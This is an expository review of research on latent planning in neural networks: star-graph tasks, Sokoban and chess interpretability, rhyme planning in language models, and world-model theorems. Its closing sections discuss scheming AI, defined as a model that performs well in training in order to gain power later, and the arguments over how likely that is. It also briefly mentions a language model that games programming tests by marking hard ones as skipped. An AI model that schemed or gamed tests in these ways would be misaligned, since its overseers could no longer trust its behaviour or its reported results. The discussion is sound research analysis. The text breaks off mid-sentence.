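The small transformer started from random weights, while the others were pretrained language models. Outsiders cannot fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues put solved examples in its prompt and turned off its hidden reasoning.

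The networks first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought them up to chance. They then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it memorised its training graphs. This pattern would be expected if training does not reward partial progress. Increasing the small transformer's depth from eight layers to 32 did not enable it to handle four steps, nor did adding attention heads or increasing its width.

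Larger models handled many branches much better than long ones. The small transformer never learned the three-step task with ten branches, whereas every fine-tuned language model did. But the results at the greatest depths were erratic. Qwen 3 32B learned five steps with four or five branches and failed with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. Difficulty doesn't obviously explain either pattern, so repeating the runs with different random seeds might change some of these limits.

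Xu and colleagues also measured the small transformer's attention. Their backtracking ratio is the share of the attention on edges that goes to the correct branch. Attention spread evenly over k branches gives a ratio of 1/k, which they found wherever the network had failed. Where it had succeeded with three or more branches, the ratio was well above 1/k. With four and five branches, the earlier layers attended to the target and the later layers to edges progressively nearer the start. This is consistent with working back from the target, but attention weights alone don't establish which calculation a network performs.

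### Discovering a procedure and executing it

Xu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on branches longer than those in their training. Models trained on five steps stayed above chance for up to eight, though one passage of the paper implies nine for GPT-4o. Surprisingly, models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing.

Discovering a procedure is therefore different from executing it. Training discovers a procedure by arriving at weights that carry it out, and the network then executes it by using those weights to solve a particular problem. The models had enough layers to execute six steps, but they learned the procedure when trained on five-step problems and not when trained on six-step problems.

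Models are also limited in how far they can carry out a procedure. On branches longer than those it had trained on, 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but further out than the right answer. The model had apparently traced the path back from the target and stopped too soon. Such errors were less common in the more capable models.

A different way of training the small transformer shows the same gap. Xu and colleagues first taught it to write out the path from the target back to the first node. They then removed the written nodes one at a time, so the network had to do more of the work internally. With two branches, it learned to plan six steps ahead without writing any nodes, twice as many as it had learned without this training. With three or more branches, it still learned to plan only three steps ahead.

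In a control experiment, the models kept writing the path. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at 20 steps, although the small transformer still failed in some settings with many branches. So the individual look-ups are easy. But the models could write down intermediate results and also saw training examples of which results to write, so the control doesn't show that a model free to write would discover the method by itself.

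Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study that question in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. In their task, a network receives the links of two separate chains and must find the end of the chain that contains a given node. It can write any number of intermediate nodes, and reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that training finds the direct method of following the chain link by link, provided that enough examples start near the end of the chain. The network then also solves chains longer than those it trained on. Without such examples, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. In this setting, at least, written reasoning doesn't remove the need for easy examples.

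### Comparing the three studies

Bachmann and Nagarajan explained the failure by saying that the cheat uses up most of the training signal and that the remaining signal is all-or-nothing. Xu and colleagues removed the cheat, and their small transformer still failed at four steps, so the all-or-nothing signal is enough to cause failure. Several of Bachmann and Nagarajan's tests used branches with four nodes after the start, so the two studies differ mostly on whether shallower planning is possible, which the earlier one did not examine.

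The contrast with Saparov and colleagues is much greater, and the obvious explanation is that their training data mixed easy and hard problems. Both groups used transformers to find the next node on a path through a graph, but their setups differed in other ways too. Saparov and colleagues let every position attend to every other, unlike in an ordinary language model, and trained on 883 million freshly generated examples. Xu and colleagues showed their small transformer the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times.

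*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training data. Its small transformers attended only to earlier tokens and were trained on 100 million fresh graphs. Networks trained only on branches with four nodes after the start failed, even with just two branches. When the same kind of network was trained on a mixture of one to four nodes, all five runs succeeded for each number of branches from two to five. The tests also used mixed lengths, but success required more than 95 per cent accuracy, so a network that guessed on the longest branches could not have passed if the lengths were equally common.

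| Nodes after the start, in training | 2 branches | 3 branches | 4 branches | 5 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 6 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 8 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of runs that succeeded. With the same task and network design, changing the training data turns failure into success. Mixing different numbers of branches while keeping the length fixed led to no successes, so variety alone isn't enough. The networks succeeded with mixed training even though the Clever Hans cheat was still available. The table also shows that easy cases don't guarantee success on longer branches, at least with this amount of training.

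### Why short branches help

Training on branches with two nodes teaches the network a single look-up, and the network gets the right answer as soon as it learns that operation. A branch with three nodes then requires only one more use of the same operation. Learning each length makes the next one learnable, so training never has to find a long combination of look-ups all at once.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for a related task in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. The network must follow a chain of k steps. Each step combines a rearrangement of N items given in the input with another that is not in the input, so the network must learn it from the training data. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution, so five layers are enough for 16 steps. But if every training example has k steps, then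 for any method that works from averages over examples, as gradient descent does, either the number of examples or the amount of computation needed grows exponentially with k.

If the data also include chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, both requirements grow only as a power of k and N. The examples don't have to come in order of difficulty, because the transformer learns the shorter chains first even when all lengths are mixed together. Initially, only the first layer receives a useful gradient, because the later layers have nothing to combine. Once the first layer can do one step, the second can learn to do two. This proof uses a specially prepared transformer and training schedule, but Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer. It learned four-step chains from a mixture of one, two and four steps, and failed when it saw only four-step chains.

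The theorem doesn't directly explain the ceilings Xu and colleagues found, because each step in Wang and colleagues' task has its own hidden rearrangement to learn, whereas every step of a star graph uses the same look-up. Training has far fewer possibilities to search when the network can reuse one operation. This may be why it sometimes succeeds at three to five steps without any easier cases.

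### From star graphs to ordinary training

The experiments by Xu and colleagues support the claim that planning several steps ahead is hard to discover when the training problems all have the same depth and the only feedback is whether the first move was right. Xu and colleagues conclude more broadly that current language models need to write out complex plans, which would make it safer to rely on monitoring their chains of thought. But ordinary training data contain problems of many depths, though they may still resemble the random graphs of Saparov and colleagues, with plenty of easy cases and too few hard ones. Nobody has measured where ordinary text falls between these random graphs and the balanced training set.

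The star graph is also unusual because it offers no partial clues, while a proof or a computer program often gives some sign of which direction is promising. Frydenlund doubts that planning is what makes the problem difficult. In one experiment, networks had to match the first node of each branch with its last. This requires only following edges, without choosing between branches, yet just 4 of 80 runs learned the full task. Working back from the target identifies the move that leads to the goal without requiring the network to compare several possible futures.

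The figures for the largest models are less certain than those for the small transformer. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples per setting, and pretraining may have given all the language models some practice with shorter chains. The threshold for beating chance is also low. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, a model passes with 26 correct answers. GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, so its ceiling of seven does not mean it plans reliably at that depth. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

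One useful experiment would hold the network and the number of examples fixed and vary the share of short branches from zero to a half, with many random seeds for each share. This would show how rare short branches can become before training stops finding the procedure. A second set of runs could vary the share of long branches, to test whether having too few of them limits the depth the network learns to handle, even when short branches are common.

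To answer the question for language models, researchers would also have to control pretraining. They could train several otherwise identical models on ordinary text plus different mixtures of multi-step problems, then measure how many steps each model can plan without writing out the steps. The tests should include tasks with partial clues and several routes to compare. Companies could also run the single-depth test on their newest models, with thousands of examples instead of 100. If they repeated it at regular points during pretraining and reinforcement learning, they would find out whether ordinary training increases latent planning depth, and whether the increase is gradual or comes in jumps.

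## Whether a network that acts well is planning inside

A network that picks the right branch of a star graph every time might be working back from the target, or it might be using a shortcut that nobody has thought of. We can't tell which from its correct answers, just as we can't use correct answers to distinguish the table from the search in the two-by-two maze. Researchers have therefore looked for planning in the activations of networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, play chess or write short texts.

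### Reading a plan and changing it

To test whether a network is planning, researchers can train a probe, usually a very simple classifier, to predict what the network will do several steps later from activations recorded before it acts. They can also change the activations and watch what the network does. In activation patching, for example, they copy some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another. A third method is to give the network extra time before it has to act, because a search may get further in that time while a stored answer stays the same.

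Decoding is weak evidence of planning on its own. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, but counting in twos takes no planning. Probes can also detect information that a network carries but never uses.

Changing a decoded move doesn't always settle whether a network is planning either. The maze table's entry "up, right" contains the second move before the agent has made the first, and editing the entry changes what the agent does. But where "right" will lead plays no part in the table's returning "up". In a system that plans, the expected result of later steps affects the choice of the first one. The most informative experiments therefore change something about a later step and check whether an earlier choice changes with it.

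A network that improves when given extra time is not using a fixed table, but it may not be planning either. DT-Net solved larger mazes when it ran for longer, yet it seems to fill in dead ends without comparing routes.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a large gap between the information they could decode from models' activations and the information the models used. They gave 14 open language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and had them write the second. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe predicted the rhyming word better from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme, than from activations at the words that followed. Ma and Rui then ran the models on a first line with a different last word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and copied activations from that run into the original one. The table gives the share of second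 lines that then rhymed with the new word.

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The Qwen and Llama models encode the rhyme at the line break, but they use the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyming word. None of the 11 smaller models exceeded 7 per cent at the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3 27B and the rest is too large to be due to chance.

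### A Sokoban player that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train networks on 10×10 levels with four boxes. They gave the networks no planning algorithm or model of how the game works. Their main network has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move and keep their activations from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

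Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and benefit from extra time. When they trained the network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller network of the same type. Increasing the number of boxes from four to seven reduced its performance by 3.5 per cent. Making the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move improved its results on harder levels by about 5 per cent, but a simpler recurrent network did not benefit from waiting.

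These results make it very unlikely that the network stores whole solutions. We would expect them from a planner, but learned rules that the network applies repeatedly might also produce them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such networks really plan or only have complex heuristics that look like planning.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights, and decoded its activations with several probes. The best probe predicted which way the agent would push a box from each square, and it got at least 90 per cent of pushes right 50 steps in advance. The researchers then altered the activations to change a probe's output, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match.

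| What the probe predicts | Decoding score | Action changed, on average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The decoding score is an F1 score, which reaches 100 only if the probe finds every case with no false alarms. For the box probe, the best case counts as a success if the agent follows any of the three alternative directions without getting the box stuck in an obvious way. A probe could predict the next box with a score of 74, but editing that information changed the action only about one time in twenty. The agent acts mainly on its plan for where the boxes go.

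The box probe also helps explain why waiting improves the network's play. During the extra steps, the decoded plan gets longer and more accurate. Without the extra steps, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step carries a small penalty. The plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removes about three quarters of the early circles. The network apparently learned during training to delay when its plan wasn't ready.

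Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which they define as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They couldn't find any values that the network assigned to competing plans. The benefit of waiting also didn't track how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do on the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

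### Routes that grow from both ends

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to read the plan. Each channel in the network's recurrent layers holds one number for every square of the board, and 59 of the 96 channels represent future moves. If a "box right" channel is high at some square, the agent will push a box right when it gets to that square. Changing the channels for box moves redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of tests. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

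With the plan this easy to read, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network constructs it:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by activating moves on the squares next to them.
2. Other weights extend these routes a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They encode where each move leads, so the network has part of a model of the game.
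3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and cancel its last few steps, so that a different route can grow.
4. When two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers made the value at a wall positive, the network stopped backtracking and planned a route through the wall. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" moves suppress each other, two competing routes both stayed active. Networks trained from four other random seeds developed similar channels and weights.

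This is planning by the definition used here, because the network computes where pushes would take a box and keeps or discards them based on the walls and targets. It also nearly meets the 2024 study's definition of search, since the competing routes are partial plans and the network selects between them.

But the network's way of choosing routes is crude. In one test, the researchers started it off with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first with strong activations, which is usually the shortest, without representing length. The account also doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, and 21 of the channels have no clear meaning.

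### Why long corridors defeated the network

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also tried their network on larger boards. Its last stage fits only one board size, so they replaced it with a small read-out of the recurrent layers. The network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. It also solved zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15×15, but failed on boards of 16×16 and larger, however long it waited.

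Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found why the network fails on such levels. The activations weaken as a route gets longer, and on a large board the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The playable area in training was only 8×8, so boxes and targets had never been very far apart.

Multiplying the weights that update the recurrent layers by 1.2 largely solved the problem. The network then completed zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of another level that it had previously failed at 30×30. Such a small change can matter because its effect compounds at every square. In a simplified calculation, a signal that keeps 80 per cent of its strength at each square has only 3.5 per cent left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept at each square to 96 per cent, which leaves 54 per cent after 15 squares. A factor of 1.4 would make the signal grow at every square,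 and in one test with that factor the plan got stuck in a loop.

The altered network has the same design as the original, so that design can represent longer plans than the original could make. The limit on plan length came from what the original network had learned, and researchers who understood the mechanism could raise it by hand.

These experiments don't contradict the theoretical argument that a network of fixed size probably cannot solve Sokoban in general, but the theory is little help in predicting where a real network will fail. The network failed on a long zig-zag corridor, which is an easy puzzle, because a signal faded. But a larger network that Guez and colleagues trained solved 80 per cent of a set of hard levels, none of which an earlier network had solved in ten attempts.

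### The third move in a chess puzzle

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It chooses a move in a single forward pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

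Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. Each has a best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

The experiments confirmed this pattern. In layer 10, the researchers replaced the activations at the third move's destination with those from a slightly altered position. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. They did the same for every other square except the first move's destination and the square they had altered. The most influential of these squares lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability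 from 50 to 37 per cent.

They also found that one attention head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and usually had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines.

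A probe could also predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a network with random weights when the probe had to name only the destination. The interventions are better evidence because altering information about a later move changes an earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead only along a single line of play, and their puzzles are unusual. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the rest.

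*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to later moves. The fifth move also affected the network's choice, and the seventh had a weaker effect. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as expected if both lines influence the choice.

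Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network's behaviour varies widely between types of puzzle, and some heads matter mainly when checkmate is near. A network that had memorised many patterns such as "sacrifice here, checkmate there" might produce some of the same effects. The heads for particular pieces are harder to explain as memorisation. If Jenner and colleagues interpret them correctly, these heads apply the rules for a rook to a square the rook has not yet reached.

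### Rhymes and articles in language models

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning in a language model. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier text that prepares for it, which they call backward planning. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it would meet only the first condition.

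Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to plan its rhymes when it writes couplets. Anthropic researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke its activations down into features, each roughly standing for one concept, and found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to suit it. In another test with 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

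Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In their main task, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights got some of the "an" cases right, and only the largest got more than 80 per cent of them right.

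Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the models chose the article. Setting these features to zero made successful models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made unsuccessful models much better at it. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither change to the word features had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

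The "accountant" features might have pushed the model towards "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features. This made the effect much weaker, so much of it must pass through intermediate features that select the article. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models use similar features to choose between "is" and "are" before a number they have yet to write, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". A model is less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit. The smaller models could often compute the number but still produced the wrong verb.

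The evidence from couplets was weaker. Qwen-3 14B produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written after this intervention. These lines led to the new rhyme no more often than the original lines did, so the models had hardly prepared for it.

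In most cases, the rhyme has little effect on how the model starts the second line, and the model retrieves it from the earlier text near the end of that line. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 takes the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A few features in the larger models do prepare short phrases, such as "in the night" for a rhyme on "night".

### Narrow mechanisms and general search

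A sceptic could say that these results reveal only special-purpose mechanisms for pushing boxes, spotting chess tactics and choosing articles, with no general ability to search. Hanna and Ameisen partly agree. They describe Qwen-3's planning as piecemeal, with larger models planning more and learning common tasks first, and they found no single mechanism behind the different tasks. Choosing "an" to suit "accountant" requires looking only one word ahead and need not involve comparing outcomes, so it can meet their two conditions without clearly being planning in the sense used here.

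However, a mechanism can be restricted to one subject and still be general within it. The Sokoban network uses the same weights on every square, so it can build routes on new boards, including ones with more boxes than it was trained on. A car's route finder also plans, though it is just as specialised. There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but only suggestive evidence that it compares lines of play.

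The objection is more convincing for language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned across a line of verse, but most of the open models showed little sign of doing so. Larger models may develop broader mechanisms, as the trend in Qwen-3 suggests, but size is not the only factor, since Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme at the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1 70B barely did. Finding one planning mechanism in a model is therefore weak evidence that it will plan in other tasks.

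### Experiments that could settle the question

For a network that plays a game, the best test would change the network's predicted outcome without changing the real position. Researchers could edit the activations so that the far end of the best route appeared blocked, then see whether the first move switched to the start of the next-best route. They would have to repeat this in thousands of new positions, blocking routes at different distances. If the first move consistently followed the edited outcomes, stored responses would be a very poor explanation. The wall experiment in Sokoban is a small version of this test.

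Cruz suggests testing networks on chess positions that are absent from the training data and on chess with slightly different rules. If the knight moved differently, a network that relied on memorised tactics would have to relearn many of them, whereas one that calculates might recover after researchers retrained only the heads that follow knight moves.

To test whether a language model plans, researchers need tasks with several options whose outcomes lie many words ahead, such as star graphs or travel itineraries. They could look for a representation of where each option leads, swap two of these representations and check whether the model's choice reversed. They could then disable the components responsible and give the model other planning tasks. If it got worse at all of them, the tasks would probably share a mechanism.

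Training may matter as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan than pretraining does, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether this happens. Hanna and Ameisen's method requires auxiliary networks that break activations into features, and few of these are publicly available for large models. Activation patching doesn't need them, however, and Ma and Rui have already used it on a model with 70 billion weights.

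## Whether the ability to plan amounts to having a goal

Showing that a network plans doesn't show that it has a lasting goal of its own. A car's route finder plans without having one. Pursuing a goal doesn't require planning either, since a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without planning. People who worry about AI systems scheming against their developers have in mind a planner that acquires a lasting goal during training and keeps pursuing it when people want something different.

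### Grabbing rubbish and running right

Simple reflexes can look like the pursuit of a goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the example of an AI that runs a fixed grabbing routine if its rubbish detector activates near the centre of its view. A robot that combined this reflex with random wandering would clear most rooms, wherever the rubbish lay, and an observer might conclude that it wanted the room clean. But it would pass a closed cupboard full of rubbish, because it does not predict what would happen if it opened the door.

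Training can produce such reflexes where developers hoped for a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The paper also points out that a language model can cheat on programming tasks through a narrow habit, such as marking every difficult test as "skip", without reasoning about what earns reward.

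### Betting on a sticky door

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. This result seems to connect competence more closely with goal-directedness.

The environment is a controlled Markov process, in which the probability of moving from state s to state s′, written Pₛₛ′(a), depends only on s and the agent's action a. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in.

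A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on the history so far and the goal. A regret bound requires the agent's probability of success to be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve, for every goal of depth up to n. With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible policy.

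For any n > 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) of every transition probability, with

|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √( 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot can try a sticky door that opens with probability P each time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then get at most k openings in 20 tries, or to press a blue button and then get more than k. The robot can't influence the door, so its best choice is the likelier option. It should press blue when k is small and red when k is large. If P is 0.35, the chance of at most six openings is 42 per cent and the chance of at most seven is 60 per cent. A perfect agent therefore switches to red at k = 7, which gives an estimate for P of 7/20, or 0.35.

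A less competent agent may switch early or late. With δ = 0.5 it might switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40. The theorem allows a larger error, 0.15. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for trying the door and one for the result, and the button uses one more, so n sub-goals allow N = (n − 1)/2 tries. The bound is the standard deviation of the frequency of openings over those tries, √(P(1 − P)/N), divided by √(1 − δ).

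Even a poor agent therefore reveals a good model if it can handle deep enough goals. An agent with δ = 0.9 lets us recover the probability that the door opens to within 0.01 if its regret bound holds for goals of about 45,500 sub-goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover accurately. If the door opened once in 10,000 tries, the error bound for a perfect agent and 20 tries would be 0.0022, 22 times the true probability.

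Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. But the average error of the recovered model still fell, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. The result depends on agents looking more than one step ahead, because an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

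### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state. The extension requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin over every bet achieves at least half the best success rate and reveals nothing. For N tries, the error is at most

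√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With 20 tries of the sticky door and δ = 0.2, this comes to 0.23, compared with 0.12 under the original theorem. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough, such as whether the door will open r times in a row or stay shut s times in a row.

The extension to hidden states proves less than it seems to. As Cifuentes explains, the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The agent only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed, and after placing that bet it can do no better than move at random. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that observed the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. The result might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

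### A goal that somebody else supplies

Both theorems take the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two other kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Identifying an agent's goal would require inverse reinforcement learning, which can fully determine the goal only from the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments.

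The theorem does not show what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. A robot that cared only about collecting stamps and ignored all other requests would fail most of the goals in the theorem, so the theorem would not apply to it. A tool with no lasting preferences could satisfy every assumption, and so could an agent that carried out every request while waiting for a chance to do something else.

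Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they say explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table that stored the right button for every bet would reveal the door's probability just as well as an agent that plans. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a complete table would be enormous, but ruling out such a table requires the argument from compactness.

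The theorem is still relevant to safety because it establishes that a general agent has the information it would need to plan for goals that nobody has tested, including harmful ones. Having this information does not determine whether the agent adopts any of those goals.

### Counting the goals that would pass training

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument about which goals training would select. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a model must understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current training episode.

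Many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, that is, to score well in training so that it can pursue its goal later. The goal might be to make paperclips, prove theorems or preserve its own weights. Models that score well without scheming seem to need much more specific goals, such as completing the assigned task. If far more goals lead to scheming, and training checks only behaviour, then training seems likely to produce a schemer.

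Carlsmith finds a loose version of this argument more persuasive than the strict version, which infers the probability of scheming from the count. The loose version holds that there are many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for models that are trained by ordinary methods and are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

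The argument is strongest as an explanation of why planning ability might matter. If a robot works by reflexes, changing what it reaches for immediately changes its behaviour, and training can correct that behaviour. A capable planner can work out that it should behave well now whatever it ultimately wants, so rewarding good behaviour constrains its goal much less.

### The 8,192 functions that fit three mazes

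In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both.

This is easy to check in the two-by-two maze, which has 16 layouts and two possible answers, "up, right" and "right, up". The three listed layouts fix three answers and leave 13 free, so 2¹³ = 8,192 functions fit the training data perfectly. Four other layouts have an open route to D, and three of those have only one correct answer. Of the 8,192 functions, 1,024 get all three right, which is one in eight, the same as guessing. By the same count, a network trained on larger mazes should do no better than chance on new ones, but DT-Net solved every test maze of the kind it had trained on.

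Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We could double the number of scheming goals, without changing the network, by treating "paperclips by 2040" and "paperclips by 2041" as different goals. They also doubt that training builds a planner with a separate slot that could hold almost any goal.

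Their objection defeats the strict version if that version gives equal weight to every function or every goal, but it does not show that scheming is improbable. The success of networks on new mazes shows that training strongly favours some functions over others. However, a competent schemer would also do well on new test problems, so we can't infer from ordinary generalisation whether training favours schemers. Carlsmith's looser version is still reasonable as a request for evidence about training, which we need to settle the question.

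### Why a count needs a measure

Suppose that N₁ scheming goals and N₂ other goals are compatible with good performance in training. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probability that training ends with any one goal of each type. The odds of getting a schemer are then

(N₁ × m₁) / (N₂ × m₂).

If there are a million times as many scheming goals as non-scheming ones, but training is a million times less likely to reach each of them, then training is equally likely to produce either kind. The counting argument roughly estimates the ratio of the number of goals of each kind (N₁/N₂), but not the ratio of the probabilities that training reaches a given goal of each kind (m₁/m₂). To complete the argument, we would need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible solution.

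Counting weight settings is better than counting functions, because some functions correspond to far more settings than others. A transformer with random weights almost surely doesn't compute parity on long strings. But training moves the weights away from their random starting values. The argument from compactness suggests a measure that favours short descriptions, but training did not find the compact solution for parity even when the objective rewarded it.

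Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has many habits, and researchers can measure how common these are. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour will spread from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward. This worked better than using the initial frequency alone. The prediction borrows the replicator equation from population genetics. In its simplest form, if L is the logarithm of the odds that the model shows the behaviour, then

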